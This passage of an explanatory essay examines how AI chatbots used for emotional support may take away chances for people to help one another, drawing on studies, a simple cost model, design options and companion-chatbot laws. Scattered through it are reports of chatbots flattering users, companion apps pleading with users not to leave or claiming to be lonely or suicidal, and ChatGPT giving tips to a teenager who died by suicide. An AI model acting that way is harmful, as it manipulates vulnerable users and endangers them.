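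Prior preference similarly affects both whom people talk to and how much they enjoy it. Shi and colleagues found that people rated a chat with an AI above a chat with a human only if they had wanted the AI beforehand, although the AI's replies were no more empathetic to them than to anyone else. In daily life people mostly choose whom they talk to, so those who already lean towards AI will enjoy it most and have the fewest experiences that might change their minds.

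An AI can also help people have a conversation they had been putting off. The Association for Psychological Science describes a 2026 experiment by Dunn and two colleagues, in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Half of them prepared for it with an AI, and the other half used the AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Dunn thinks it helped them to work out how to begin. An AI may therefore make Ana more likely to talk to Joyce if it asks what she would say to her, and less likely if it leaves her feeling there is nothing left to say.

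## What happens to the people who would have been asked for help

Suppose Ana tells a chatbot about her bad night when she would otherwise have phoned Joyce. Researchers have measured how people like Ana feel afterwards, but hardly anyone has measured how people like Joyce feel. In the five-minute chats that Shi and colleagues ran, 1,069 people took part in the human conversations. About half of them were assigned to listen to a stranger and, like the AI, were told to respond with support and empathy. The researchers left these listeners out of the analysis because they were studying the people who shared their troubles. Comparing the listeners' moods before and after the chats would have been a crude test of whether helping benefits the helper.

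The closest evidence comes from places where strangers, classmates and colleagues answer one another's questions. Most of it concerns practical help, and most of it measures the number of requests rather than the helpers' well-being.

### Strangers on question-and-answer sites

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers post questions and volunteers answer them for free. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives monthly counts from the site's public data:

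| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

Questions had already fallen by nearly half before ChatGPT came out, and many users blame quick closures by moderators and a harsh tone towards beginners. But that earlier decline averaged about 7% a year. At that pace, the site would still have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026.

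In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect, either because their users had trouble accessing it or because it did badly on their subjects. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites. In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) also found a fall on Stack Overflow, mostly among newer users, but no decline in Reddit communities for software developers. They suggested that social ties had protected the Reddit groups.

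Newer work supports the Reddit finding. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice on matters such as law and money with 90 hobby communities over the same months. Posts asking for advice rose by about 5% relative to the hobby groups, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. They also checked that AI-written posts weren't hiding a decline in human ones. However, their main comparison ends in May 2023, when people had only had six months to get used to asking ChatGPT.

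Stack Overflow's collapse is therefore a poor guide to what happens everywhere, but it does show which requests for help can disappear first. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, sorted Python questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from an average of 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. If those shares held across the whole site, basic questions fell from about 36,500 a month to fewer than 300, and advanced questions also fell, from about 16,000 to 2,200.

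So a volunteer who knows only the basics has lost nearly every chance to help. If the same happened in a recovery group, someone five weeks sober, who can talk a friend through an ordinary craving but not a suicidal crisis, would lose the calls they could handle.

### Who stopped answering

Some of the best-qualified helpers left too. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland tracked 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate. In InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026), Ching attributes this to AI's ability to produce expert-looking answers instantly, which may leave people who spent years acquiring their knowledge feeling that nobody recognises or values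 their contributions.

If Ching is right, people can lose their reason to help while there are still people to help. But activity records show only when people stopped, not why, so experts may instead have left because fewer questions were worth their time.

Another study found that the regulars stayed and the newcomers didn't. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes how Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University followed seven smaller sites from the same network as Stack Overflow between 2016 and 2025. They measured how many newcomers were still active a year after arriving:

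| Sites | Before generative AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence, data science | 11.5% | 6.0% |
| Statistics, physics, chemistry | 12.7% | 9.7% |
| Cooking, travel | 6.9% | 5.1% |

The most active users were about as likely to stay as before. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ching, who studied a much larger site and sorted people by reputation, not by how often they took part.

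Losing newcomers matters because they are the future helpers. Someone asks a simple question, comes back with a harder one, and months later answers somebody else's simple question, much as a newcomer to AA eventually becomes a sponsor. When a chatbot answers the first question, the site may lose the answers that person would later have given.

The people who remained don't seem to have been competing to help. Du and colleagues found that the typical wait for a first answer rose by two to five hours in all three groups of sites. If there had been a surplus of willing helpers, waits should have got shorter, unless the remaining questions were also harder.

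### Why a coding question is an imperfect stand-in

A correct bug fix works equally well whoever supplies it, but comfort seems to count for more when it comes from a person, so Stack Overflow probably overstates how many calls Joyce would lose. However, people may take their most embarrassing troubles to a machine first because it won't judge them, in which case Stack Overflow would understate the loss.

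The helpers' rewards also differ. A Stack Overflow volunteer earns reputation points, and one answer can help thousands of later readers. Joyce helps only Ana, but she knows her and will see next week whether she is better. A volunteer who misses one question can look for another, but Joyce can't look for another friend who is having a bad night.

Practical help can matter emotionally too. Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of Stack Overflow, published a reader's letter in *If we do not stop to help each other* (2026). In 2013 the reader was serving with the US Air Force in the Philippines during a siege while studying full time online. Friends and relatives who were software engineers ignored requests for help, but strangers on Stack Overflow answered. The reader wrote that these strangers "made me feel like I mattered", and also liked that the questions might help others in the same position. Someone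 who asks on a public site can help later readers, which a private chat with an AI doesn't allow. One grateful letter to a founder can't show how common such feelings were, and it comes from someone who received help, not from a volunteer.

### Classmates

Hou, Man and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American universities between June and October 2024 for *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*. The students knew the people they had stopped asking for help. Thirteen described requests for help that now went through AI in some way. Friends sent them ChatGPT's output or told them to ask it themselves. One first-year student said that anyone who admits to struggling is likely to hear "just ChatGPT that instead".

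One fourth-year student said that when classmates asked her questions, she asked ChatGPT and passed on the answers. They thanked her for helping so much. "I'm like, 'I did nothing,'" she said. Helpers seem to gain most when they can see that their own effort made a difference, so AI can take away some of the benefit even when people still ask each other for help.

Some students also asked each other for help less often. A third-year student said that he and his friends usually didn't ask each other when ChatGPT could solve the problem, though he found a friend's help more comforting and missed the camaraderie of struggling through an assignment together. The fourth-year student said her class Discord groups had gone quiet because ChatGPT answered most of the questions. Another fourth-year, who sat on the board of an honour society, saw less contact between beginners and experienced students.

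Eleven of the 17 had noticed effects on their learning community, such as isolation. Hou and colleagues describe the changes as anecdotal and call for research to confirm them. People may notice a change in others more easily than in themselves. One first-year thought his peers had become less social and asked each other fewer questions, but said that AI had affected him "only a little bit". Class groups might also have gone quiet for other reasons, such as students moving to a different app.

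### Colleagues

Several surveys suggest that the same thing is happening in offices. FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* reports that 74% of employees who regularly use AI ask a chatbot questions they would once have asked a colleague. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), 20% of 1,106 employed American adults said AI now handled at least one task that they had previously passed to a coworker or contractor. The second figure is lower because Epoch AI asked all workers, including those who never use AI, and because people hand over whole tasks less often than they ask questions.

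Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, tested whether AI causes the change. They gave 248 office workers descriptions of tasks, some done with AI and some without, and asked how likely they would be to turn to a colleague for help afterwards. Participants said they would be less likely to do so after the AI tasks, particularly brainstorming. The effect was stronger for ordinary staff than for managers. Because the researchers varied the descriptions, differences between people who use AI and people who don't can't explain the result. However, participants were predicting their behaviour in imaginary situations.

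Colleagues who get fewer questions may not mind. Axios' *AI is making the workplace lonelier* (2025) quotes someone who feels "a little annoyed" when asked a question that a quick search could have answered. Questions can also overload a company's most knowledgeable people. But Axios reports that some of Anthropic's engineers have noticed fewer opportunities for mentorship now that they take questions to Claude. TechRadar's *Report warns employees are increasingly asking AI questions* cites a SurveyMonkey study in which 77% of workers wanted more chances to brainstorm with colleagues. Workers may therefore regret losing contact with colleagues, even if asking AI saves them time.

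There is also some evidence that AI leads people to help others more. One study that Chow and colleagues review linked frequent use of AI at work to loneliness and poor sleep, but also to helping colleagues more, apparently because the users wanted company. SmarterArticles mentions research on about 12,000 office workers in which generative AI widened people's networks but also nudged them towards colleagues they already relied on. Trusted experts might therefore get as many questions as before, while new employees get none.

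### Recovery groups and AI sponsors

Evidence on emotional support is much thinner. Ibrahim and Zaki also counted posts in 29 Reddit communities where people mainly want another person to hear them, such as groups for grief and suicidal thoughts. They draw no conclusion about whether these groups lost more posts than the practical ones, because posting trends in the two kinds of group were already diverging before ChatGPT, at rates close to the effects they were trying to measure.

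They also chose not to follow individual accounts, since tracing people through forums for grief, abuse or crisis could expose them. That is a good reason, but you can't tell from post totals whether somebody who used to reply to strangers every night has stopped. AA is hard to study for similar reasons, because it protects its members' anonymity and nobody logs their phone calls. Researchers could ask sponsors to count the calls they get each week, and ask newcomers how often they used a chatbot instead. Nobody seems to have done so.

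Nor does anyone seem to have studied people who use a chatbot as a sponsor. The Calix Society, a fellowship of Catholics in recovery, has a blog post that tests the idea against the usual advice on choosing one. A sponsor should:

1. have worked through the twelve steps
2. be active in a twelve-step programme
3. not be somebody the newcomer might be attracted to
4. be willing to spend time on the steps
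5. answer questions about them
6. give frank criticism without being horrified by past misdeeds

According to the post, an AI passes the last four tests but can never pass the first two, which require a person's experience. The post probably overrates AI's capacity for frank criticism, given how readily chatbots take the user's side.

The six requirements cover what the newcomer needs but not what sponsoring does for the sponsor. Smith described sponsoring as insurance against his own relapse. Even an AI that knew the steps perfectly and criticised fearlessly would leave an experienced member without a newcomer to guide. That member would also not be asked to sponsor, and one sponsor in the English interviews took being asked as a sign that her own recovery was going well. A newcomer who keeps a human sponsor and talks to a chatbot only at 3 a.m. takes much less away from the sponsor, and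 may let the sponsor sleep.

### How much replacement is too much

A simple model shows how much the helper matters. Let *a* be the value of an AI conversation to the person who wants help. A conversation with another person is worth *r* to the one who asks and *g* to the one who helps. Let *s* be the share of AI conversations that replace a human one.

Each AI conversation adds *a*, but a share *s* of them replace a human conversation worth *r* + *g*. The average effect is therefore *a* − *s* × (*r* + *g*), which is positive when *s* is below *a* / (*r* + *g*).

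Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers here are assumptions. Suppose an AI conversation is worth 1 and a human one is worth slightly more to the person asking, at 1.2:

| Effect on the helper | *g* | AI support adds value if it replaces fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits a lot | 0.8 | 50% of conversations |
| Unaffected | 0 | 83% |
| Slightly worn down | −0.2 | 100% |

AI support can replace most human conversations and still do more good than harm if helping does nothing for Joyce, but only up to half of them if helping benefits her a lot.

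With a helper benefit of 0.8, users gain but users and helpers together lose when between 50% and 83% of AI conversations replace a human one. If 60 of 100 AI conversations do so, the users gain 100 from the AI and lose 60 × 1.2 = 72 from the missed human conversations, a net gain of 28. The helpers lose 60 × 0.8 = 48, which leaves a total loss of 20. A researcher who surveyed only the users would conclude that the AI was doing good.

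The survey figures are shares of people, while *s* is a share of conversations, so they can't be used as estimates of it. FM magazine's 74% would include an employee who has taken only one question to a chatbot instead of a colleague, and an isolated person might have hundreds of AI conversations that replace nothing. The share of conversations replaced could therefore be far lower than the share of people who have ever replaced one.

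The model also leaves out help that the asker would later have returned. If Ana phones Joyce, Joyce may feel freer to phone Ana. Suppose each human conversation has a one-in-four chance of leading to another that wouldn't have happened otherwise, and that each of those has the same chance of leading to one more. The value of the first conversation then rises by a third, since 1 / (1 − 0.25) = 1.33. The limits in the table fall from 50% to 37.5%, from 83% to 62.5%, and from 100% to 75%.

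An AI can also start such a chain, for example by helping someone prepare for a difficult talk. If one in ten AI conversations leads to a human conversation that wouldn't otherwise have happened, each limit in the table rises by ten percentage points.

When people are waiting for help, the helper may lose nothing if one of them turns to AI instead. A crisis-line volunteer takes the next call, and a caller who might have given up gets through. The helpers who lose out are those with nobody else waiting, as is usually the case for a friend.

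The model also uses a single value of *g* for everyone, though *g* is probably near zero or negative for an overloaded sponsor and larger for someone who rarely gets a call. The same amount of replacement could therefore help one group and harm another.

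## Designs that keep people helping one another

How developers build an AI partly determines how many human conversations it replaces and what people get out of those that remain. An AI can coach the person giving help, send its users to other people, invite them to help somebody, or avoid behaviour that keeps them talking to it. Coaching has the best evidence, from several randomized trials, but those trials mostly measured how well people helped and included little on how helping affected the helpers.

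### Coaching the person who helps

People who want to help a stranger online often don't know what to say. For *PeerPen*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 users of online mental health communities. Eight mostly read posts and said they seldom joined in because they felt uncomfortable writing supportive replies. If an AI made writing easier, some of them might start helping.

*Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial of this kind of tool, run in 2021, before ChatGPT came out. The trial recruited 300 users of TalkLife, a peer support platform for mental health. After a short lesson in empathy, each wrote replies to ten existing posts by people seeking support. Of these users, 139 were randomly assigned to write with an AI called HAILEY, which suggested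 sentences to insert or replace. For example, it might suggest changing "Don't worry!" to "It must be a real struggle!" The other 161 wrote without it.

Other TalkLife users then compared the replies. They found the AI-assisted reply more empathic 47% of the time and the unassisted one 37% of the time, and rated the rest as equal. Software that scores empathy from 0 to 6 also found a difference:

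| Helpers | Average score without HAILEY | Average score with HAILEY |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.48 | 1.77 |
| Those who said replies were hard to write | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| Those who did not | 1.60 | 1.79 |

HAILEY seems to have helped people who struggled score almost as high as the rest. But the researchers asked people how hard the task was only after they had finished writing, so having the AI may have changed who called it hard. Even the best scores were low for a scale that runs to 6.

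The trial shows less about the helpers. About 70% of those who had HAILEY felt more confident about giving support afterwards, but writing ten replies might have had that effect without an AI. The replies never went to the people who had written the posts, so nobody found out whether they had comforted anyone. One participant complained that the suggestions kept assuming the participant had been through the same thing as the person who wrote the post. In a mutual aid group, shared experience is a large part of why members trust one another, and a helper who accepted such a suggestion would be claiming an experience they hadn't had.

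Later trials let people practise on simulated clients. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked 968 Americans to comfort an AI playing someone with a problem such as a lost job or a relative's cancer. Each person had three short conversations. Between conversations, one group got personal feedback from an AI coach, one watched brief videos by a human coach, one got both and one got neither. An AI judge scored how well participants showed empathy. Compared with no coaching, the videos raised scores by 0.55 standard deviations, the AI coach by 0.98 and the two together by 1.26. Human raters mostly agreed with the AI judge about which conversations were better. Participants rarely copied the coach's sentences, and their replies stayed far more varied than those of AI models doing the same task.

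The coach's standard for good help, however, suits counselling better than AA. It discouraged people from giving unsolicited advice and from turning the conversation to themselves. AA members help by telling their own story, and Riessman thought that people persuade themselves by advising others. The rule against unsolicited advice may do little harm in AA, because a newcomer who asks for a sponsor is also asking for advice. But a coach that marked people down for talking about their own drinking would discourage much of the help a fellow alcoholic can offer. *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) examines a similar mismatch between what trained peer supporters do with an AI's suggestions and what mental health professionals expect of them.

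Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise on simulated patients with or without AI feedback. Those who got feedback became better at asking questions and reflecting back what the patient had said. Those who only practised became less empathic, yet more confident in their ability to draw patients out. The researchers think this happened because the simulated patients resisted bad suggestions but responded no differently to empathic remarks, so practice taught people to make fewer suggestions but not to show empathy.

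Overall, feedback made no significant difference to the novices' confidence. If helping benefits people partly by making them more confident, they may get that benefit whether or not they help well. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues found that 87% of participants thought they had shown a good deal of understanding in their conversations, but the AI judge agreed in only 9% of cases. Neither trial tracked participants' real conversations, so we don't know whether training led them to help others more often.

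### Whether the help still feels like the helper's own

The PeerPen participants answered four or five real posts on a mock-up of Reddit. One feature of the tool drafted a whole reply, and the other suggested changes to a reply the participant had already written. People who wrote first and revised afterwards tended to describe the work as a collaboration, and one said the split was about half and half. When the AI wrote first, several felt like proofreaders. One participant said using the tool felt like "cheating the system, not really helping someone".

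That resembles the experience of the student who asked ChatGPT her classmates' questions and felt she had done nothing to earn their thanks. Kim and colleagues conclude that people feel more ownership when the message starts with them and they decide what to change. Two participants also said they would normally draw on their own experience, which the AI couldn't do for them. However, some participants who usually only read posts said the tool would make them more willing to reply. All of them were reacting to an hour with a prototype, and no one in distress received the replies.

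AI assistance could also affect helpers who never use it. Participants expected that once such tools became common, readers would suspect people of using AI even in replies they had written unaided. Kim and colleagues call this "authorship spillover". If it happens, someone who spends half an hour on a careful reply may get less thanks, and so less evidence that the reply helped.

Koko, a company whose users ask one another for emotional support, has tried AI-assisted peer support with real recipients. Its co-founder, Rob Morris, had earlier led the trial of Panoply. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, Koko ran a test in October 2022 in which users could generate a reply with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, and then edit, send or reject it. The test covered about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages. Recipients rated the AI-assisted messages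 significantly higher than those people wrote alone, and response times halved to well under a minute, but Koko ended the test after a few days because, in Morris's words, it "felt kind of sterile".

In January 2023, Morris wrote on Twitter that the test "didn't work" once people found out that a machine had helped write the messages. He later told Gizmodo that by "people" he meant himself and his team, though many readers had thought he meant recipients who felt let down on learning that Koko had deceived them. He said that Koko had explained the AI when users signed up, and that each assisted message carried a note saying a bot had helped write it. If so, recipients knew all along and still gave the messages high ratings, so the episode can't show how they would react to learning the truth later.

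Morris himself was less enthusiastic. In Fast Company Middle East's *People are using AI for therapy*, he says that AI-written messages seem right, "But I don't feel supported." Better evidence comes from the experiments that Kumar and colleagues review, in which people felt less heard by a message when they learned that an AI had written it. But those experiments tested replies from an AI, and people may respond differently to a message that a person has chosen, edited and sent.

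Koko's ratings and response times also don't measure how the test affected the people sending replies. Approving a reply in less than a minute is easier than writing one, but it leaves little room for what may make helping worthwhile, such as putting into words what has worked for you. An AI coach that comments only after the helper has written a draft keeps more of these benefits. The helper is still a real person whom somebody has asked for help, and can still learn whether the help worked.

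### Sending users to other people

Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius (2026) propose chatbots that teach people how to make friends and refer them to local groups. Their paper, *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction*, bases this on power-dependence theory, which holds that people depend more on a source of something they need when they have fewer alternatives. On this view, a user with no friends to call will depend heavily on a chatbot for company. The proposal is theoretical, and they haven't tested it.

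Early chatbots rarely made such referrals. KJZZ (2023), an Arizona radio station, reported on a test of ChatGPT with questions about addiction, violence and health. ChatGPT understood 91% of the addiction questions, but almost 80% of its answers across all the topics did not mention a crisis resource. The resources named in the other answers included AA.

More recent chatbots still give uneven advice about drinking. *Assessing Generative AI Chatbots for Alcohol Misuse Support* (Uscher-Pines, Sousa and colleagues, 2026), a RAND-led study, tested seven publicly available chatbots. The researchers invented a person with a drinking problem and sent each chatbot 25 messages, based on real Reddit posts, over seven simulated days. Four clinicians then rated the conversations. Average scores were highest for empathy, at 4.6 out of 5, and lowest for the quality of the information, at 2.7. The chatbots'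 overall averages ranged from 2.1 to 4.5, and those designed for mental health did no better than general assistants. All seven gave some advice that the clinicians considered inappropriate, overstated or wrong.

The clinicians also rated usefulness, responsiveness and awareness of scope. Awareness of scope presumably covers knowing when a user needs other help, but a chatbot could score well on that by recommending a doctor, so the ratings don't show how often the chatbots encouraged the drinker to go to a meeting. High empathy combined with weak information is also a concern, because somebody who feels understood has less reason to look for better advice.

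Developers can make a chatbot refer users to other people more often. In *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, a bot that researchers had instructed to follow clinical guidelines recommended peer support in 11 of 16 cases. Getting people to act on the suggestion is harder. The best evidence that encouragement works comes from trials of twelve-step facilitation, in which professionals gave the encouragement. An AI's encouragement might work less well, since patients may take a therapist they have met more seriously, but it could reach many more people.

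In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety for up to 12 months as they used Ash, an AI model for mental health support. Some of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash. The model validated users' feelings in 97% of conversation segments and encouraged them to draw on the people around them in 7.8%. It gave this encouragement more often to users who were more depressed at the start. Users reported less loneliness and more social interaction over time.

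Hull and colleagues had no comparison group, so some users may have improved anyway. They also included only people who completed at least one follow-up assessment and excluded anyone with a severe alcohol or drug problem. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) found that satisfaction with relationships rose among Ash users too, but it couldn't establish cause, and its participants used the app more than a random sample of users did. Both studies are evidence against the idea that talking to any AI about your troubles must lead to isolation, but neither shows that people call someone when the AI suggests it.

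Nobody seems to have randomly assigned users to an AI that prompts them to contact a friend and then counted how often they did. The closest study is the experiment by Dunn and two colleagues, in which people who used an AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it. Researchers usually measure feelings instead. *AI-Based Social Connection Interventions of Emerging Categories of Support for Older Adults*, a 2026 review of 47 articles, found that loneliness was the outcome measured most often. It fell in 12 studies, and results were mixed or non-significant in eight. A person can feel less lonely because an AI is good company, so loneliness scores can't show whether an AI has led anyone to contact other people.

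Software can also match people with similar troubles. Levonian, Zent and colleagues (2022), in *Some other poor soul's problems*, tried this on CaringBridge, a site where patients and carers write blogs about an illness. For 12 weeks, 79 bloggers got a weekly email recommending other people's blogs on the site. They clicked on 5% of the recommendations. Fewer than half of the bloggers clicked on any, and fewer still left a comment or reacted visibly. But the emails led to hundreds of repeat visits and extra interactions, and the researchers found no sign of harm to the people who got the emails or to the bloggers recommended to them.

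This was a feasibility study, which tests whether a larger trial would be worthwhile, so it didn't measure whether anyone's health or mood improved. It may be reasonable to accept low uptake in order to leave people free to choose. Levonian and colleagues point out that people may gain more from giving support to peers than from receiving it, but that it can be distressing when a contact suddenly stops writing or dies. Matching Ana with somebody else who is a few weeks sober could give her both a listener and someone to listen to, which a helpline referral can't.

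### Inviting the user to help somebody

An AI could also ask its users to help others. After Ana has talked through her bad night, the chatbot might ask whether she would like to write a few lines to someone in their first week without a drink. None of the trials of AI coaching or matching tested this. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers asked people to help, and it is mixed. School students who wrote advice got slightly better grades, but breast cancer patients did worse in groups that prompted them to help one another.

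Those experiments give some guidance on how to design the invitation:

- It should come after users have had a chance to talk about their own troubles. A chatbot can offer this in private.
- It should be easy to refuse, because helping does more for people who choose it.
- The letter should go to a real person who can reply, so that the writer can find out whether it was useful.
- It should go first to users who seldom get a chance to help, since they probably have the most to gain.

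The third point is the hardest to put into practice. Someone would have to check the letters, because a frightened newcomer could receive dangerous advice, such as to stop heavy drinking suddenly. There might also be far more willing writers than readers. A company could solve both problems cheaply by inventing readers, but then users would be caring for a fiction, as they do when a companion app claims to be lonely. Participants in Kumar and colleagues' study also comforted an AI, but they knew it was for practice.

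Some designers are moving in the opposite direction and simulating support groups with AI agents. In *From Dyads to Groups*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments in which people got emotional support from either one AI agent or several. People rated the group's support as more helpful, apparently because they felt more connected to it. The mix of sympathy and practical advice mattered more than the number of agents, which made little difference. Hu and colleagues note that members of human support groups both give and receive support, and that much of the benefit comes from this. Agents in an AI group have no troubles of their own, so users have nobody to help.

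### Limits on flattery, need and constant availability

The last type of design restricts what the AI does. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* analyses several traits that developers could limit, including anxious attachment, a tendency to make users feel protective, and the lack of any natural end to the relationship. It presents the links between these traits and harm as hypotheses for others to test. No trial has tested a full set of limits, but some experiments described earlier come close to testing one limit each:

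| Limit | Closest experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less flattery | Ibrahim and colleagues compared a neutral AI with a flattering one for three weeks | Slightly more satisfaction with real relationships, but no more time with people |
| No claims of need | De Freitas and colleagues compared a friendly goodbye with a plea to stay | People left sooner |
| Less availability | Zhao and colleagues asked people to give up AI assistants for two weeks | More time with other people |

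The limit on flattery has the most direct evidence but may be the least popular with users, since many people prefer an AI that flatters them. A ban on the AI claiming to need the user looks easier, because the wellbeing app Flourish already operates without manipulative goodbyes.

Limiting availability involves a harder trade-off, because an AI that closed at midnight would push some people to phone a friend and leave others alone at 3 a.m. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues can't show how many people would fall into each group, because most of its participants used AI mainly for productivity. Limits can also upset people who are already attached. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* describes a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the companion if he could no longer talk to it. The paper points to the Tamagotchi, a digital pet from the 1990s, as a gentler model. Neglected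 pets died, which distressed some children, but some well-kept ones grew up, found a partner and left. A companion could be designed to end the relationship on similarly good terms, though nobody has shown that users would accept it.

Some AI companies have published rules on emotional reliance. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, telling the models to support users' ties to other people and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows Claude to support people who rely on it emotionally, while showing that it cares about their having other good sources of support. These rules state what the companies intend, but finding out how far the models comply takes independent testing. A company can also change these rules unless a law requires them.

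Both rules mainly concern whether users have somebody else to turn to, and much less whether anybody turns to them. The same is true of limits in general. An AI that doesn't flatter, plead or keep people up all night leaves them more time and perhaps more patience for others, but it doesn't give them anyone to help. Ana may close the app at ten o'clock and watch television. Before she or Joyce phones the other, the caller still has to know that the call would be welcome.

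## Laws and public programmes

A company can drop its own rules on emotional reliance at any time, but it has to follow the law. New York, California and China now have laws on companion chatbots, and most of their requirements concern suicide, deception or children. Governments can also pay for human help. Researchers have tested this approach more thoroughly than the chatbot laws, though mostly for its effects on the people who receive the help.

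### What the laws require

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who it covers | Reminders or time limits | Duty in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | In force | All users | "Not a human" notice at the start and every three hours | Refer the user to a crisis service |
| California, SB 243 | In force | All users, with extra duties for minors | Minors: break reminder every three hours | Follow a published protocol and refer the user to a crisis service |
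| China, Interim Measures | In force | All users, with extra duties for minors and older people | Reminder every two hours | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| New York, 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Under-18s | None | No separate duty, but a ban on output that promotes self-harm |
| California, SB 1119 | Main duties start 1 July 2027 | Under-18s | One hour a session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the limits | Tell a linked parent or connect the child to a helpline |

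New York's first law has applied since 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) covers only systems that remember earlier conversations, ask about feelings unprompted and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. It excludes products designed and marketed mainly for productivity, so a general assistant may fall outside it even if many people confide in it.

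The second New York law has a much wider reach, covering almost any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists twelve features that companies may not offer to minors, including claims to feel human emotions, claims to have a personal relationship with the user, emotional appeals, flattery, and encouragement to keep secrets or "self-isolate". A companion that obeyed these rules couldn't plead with a 15-year-old not to leave, so the law would prevent much of the caregiving capture among minors.

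The chatbot is not allowed to use personal matters that a minor mentioned more than twelve hours earlier, which might also prevent useful follow-up. If a boy says on Monday that he will phone a friend, the chatbot apparently can't ask on Wednesday whether he did. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that several of the categories are broad or undefined, which makes it hard to say where ordinary responsiveness ends.

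California's SB 243 (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. It was the first chatbot law with protections tailored to minors, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which replaces those protections and has OpenAI's support. The new law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026).

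*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging a child from taking breaks, expressing romantic interest, claiming to have emotions or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The rule on emotional support is the closest either state comes to the displacement argument. The new law removes SB 243's duties towards minors but delays most of their replacements until July 2027, so California's break reminder may lapse for some months.

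Congress has not followed the states. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar AI companions for minors and require age checks. But Levy wrote a year later that Congress was doing little to regulate AI and that President Trump had warned states against regulating it.

### China's rule on real relationships

China's Interim Measures took effect on 15 July 2026 (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). They cover services that imitate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They prohibit virtual partners and virtual relatives for all minors (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

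Several articles apply to adults too. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct them by continuing the conversation, which would rule out the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and his co-authors recorded. Providers also may not make replacing social interaction a goal of the service. A service could still replace a great deal of social interaction without breaking this rule, because the rule covers only the goal.

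In City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the most relevant article prohibits services from pandering to users in a way that makes them dependent or addicted and so damages their real relationships. If regulators have to prove each of these steps, they will need evidence that researchers have not been able to produce in month-long trials. The maximum fine is also small for a large company, at 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or twice that if somebody's life or health suffers.

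The same document encourages companies to expand into companionship for older people but requires them to show these users safety warnings. De Freitas considers older people especially vulnerable to caregiving capture.

### Whether notices and time limits change anything

A notice that a chatbot isn't human protects people who would otherwise be deceived, but most people who confide in an AI already know what it is. Everyone in Shi and colleagues' experiments knew when they were talking to an AI, and most of those who had talked to one still wanted an AI next time. The young woman whose AI companion threatened suicide was frightened even though she knew it wasn't a person.

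Most users will never see a break reminder. Brookings' *What happens when AI chatbots replace real human connection* reports that Character.AI users spent an average of 93 minutes a day with its chatbots in 2024, so a reminder after two or three continuous hours would reach only the heaviest users. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial, people's preferences shifted towards AI even though the researchers asked for only five minutes of use a day.

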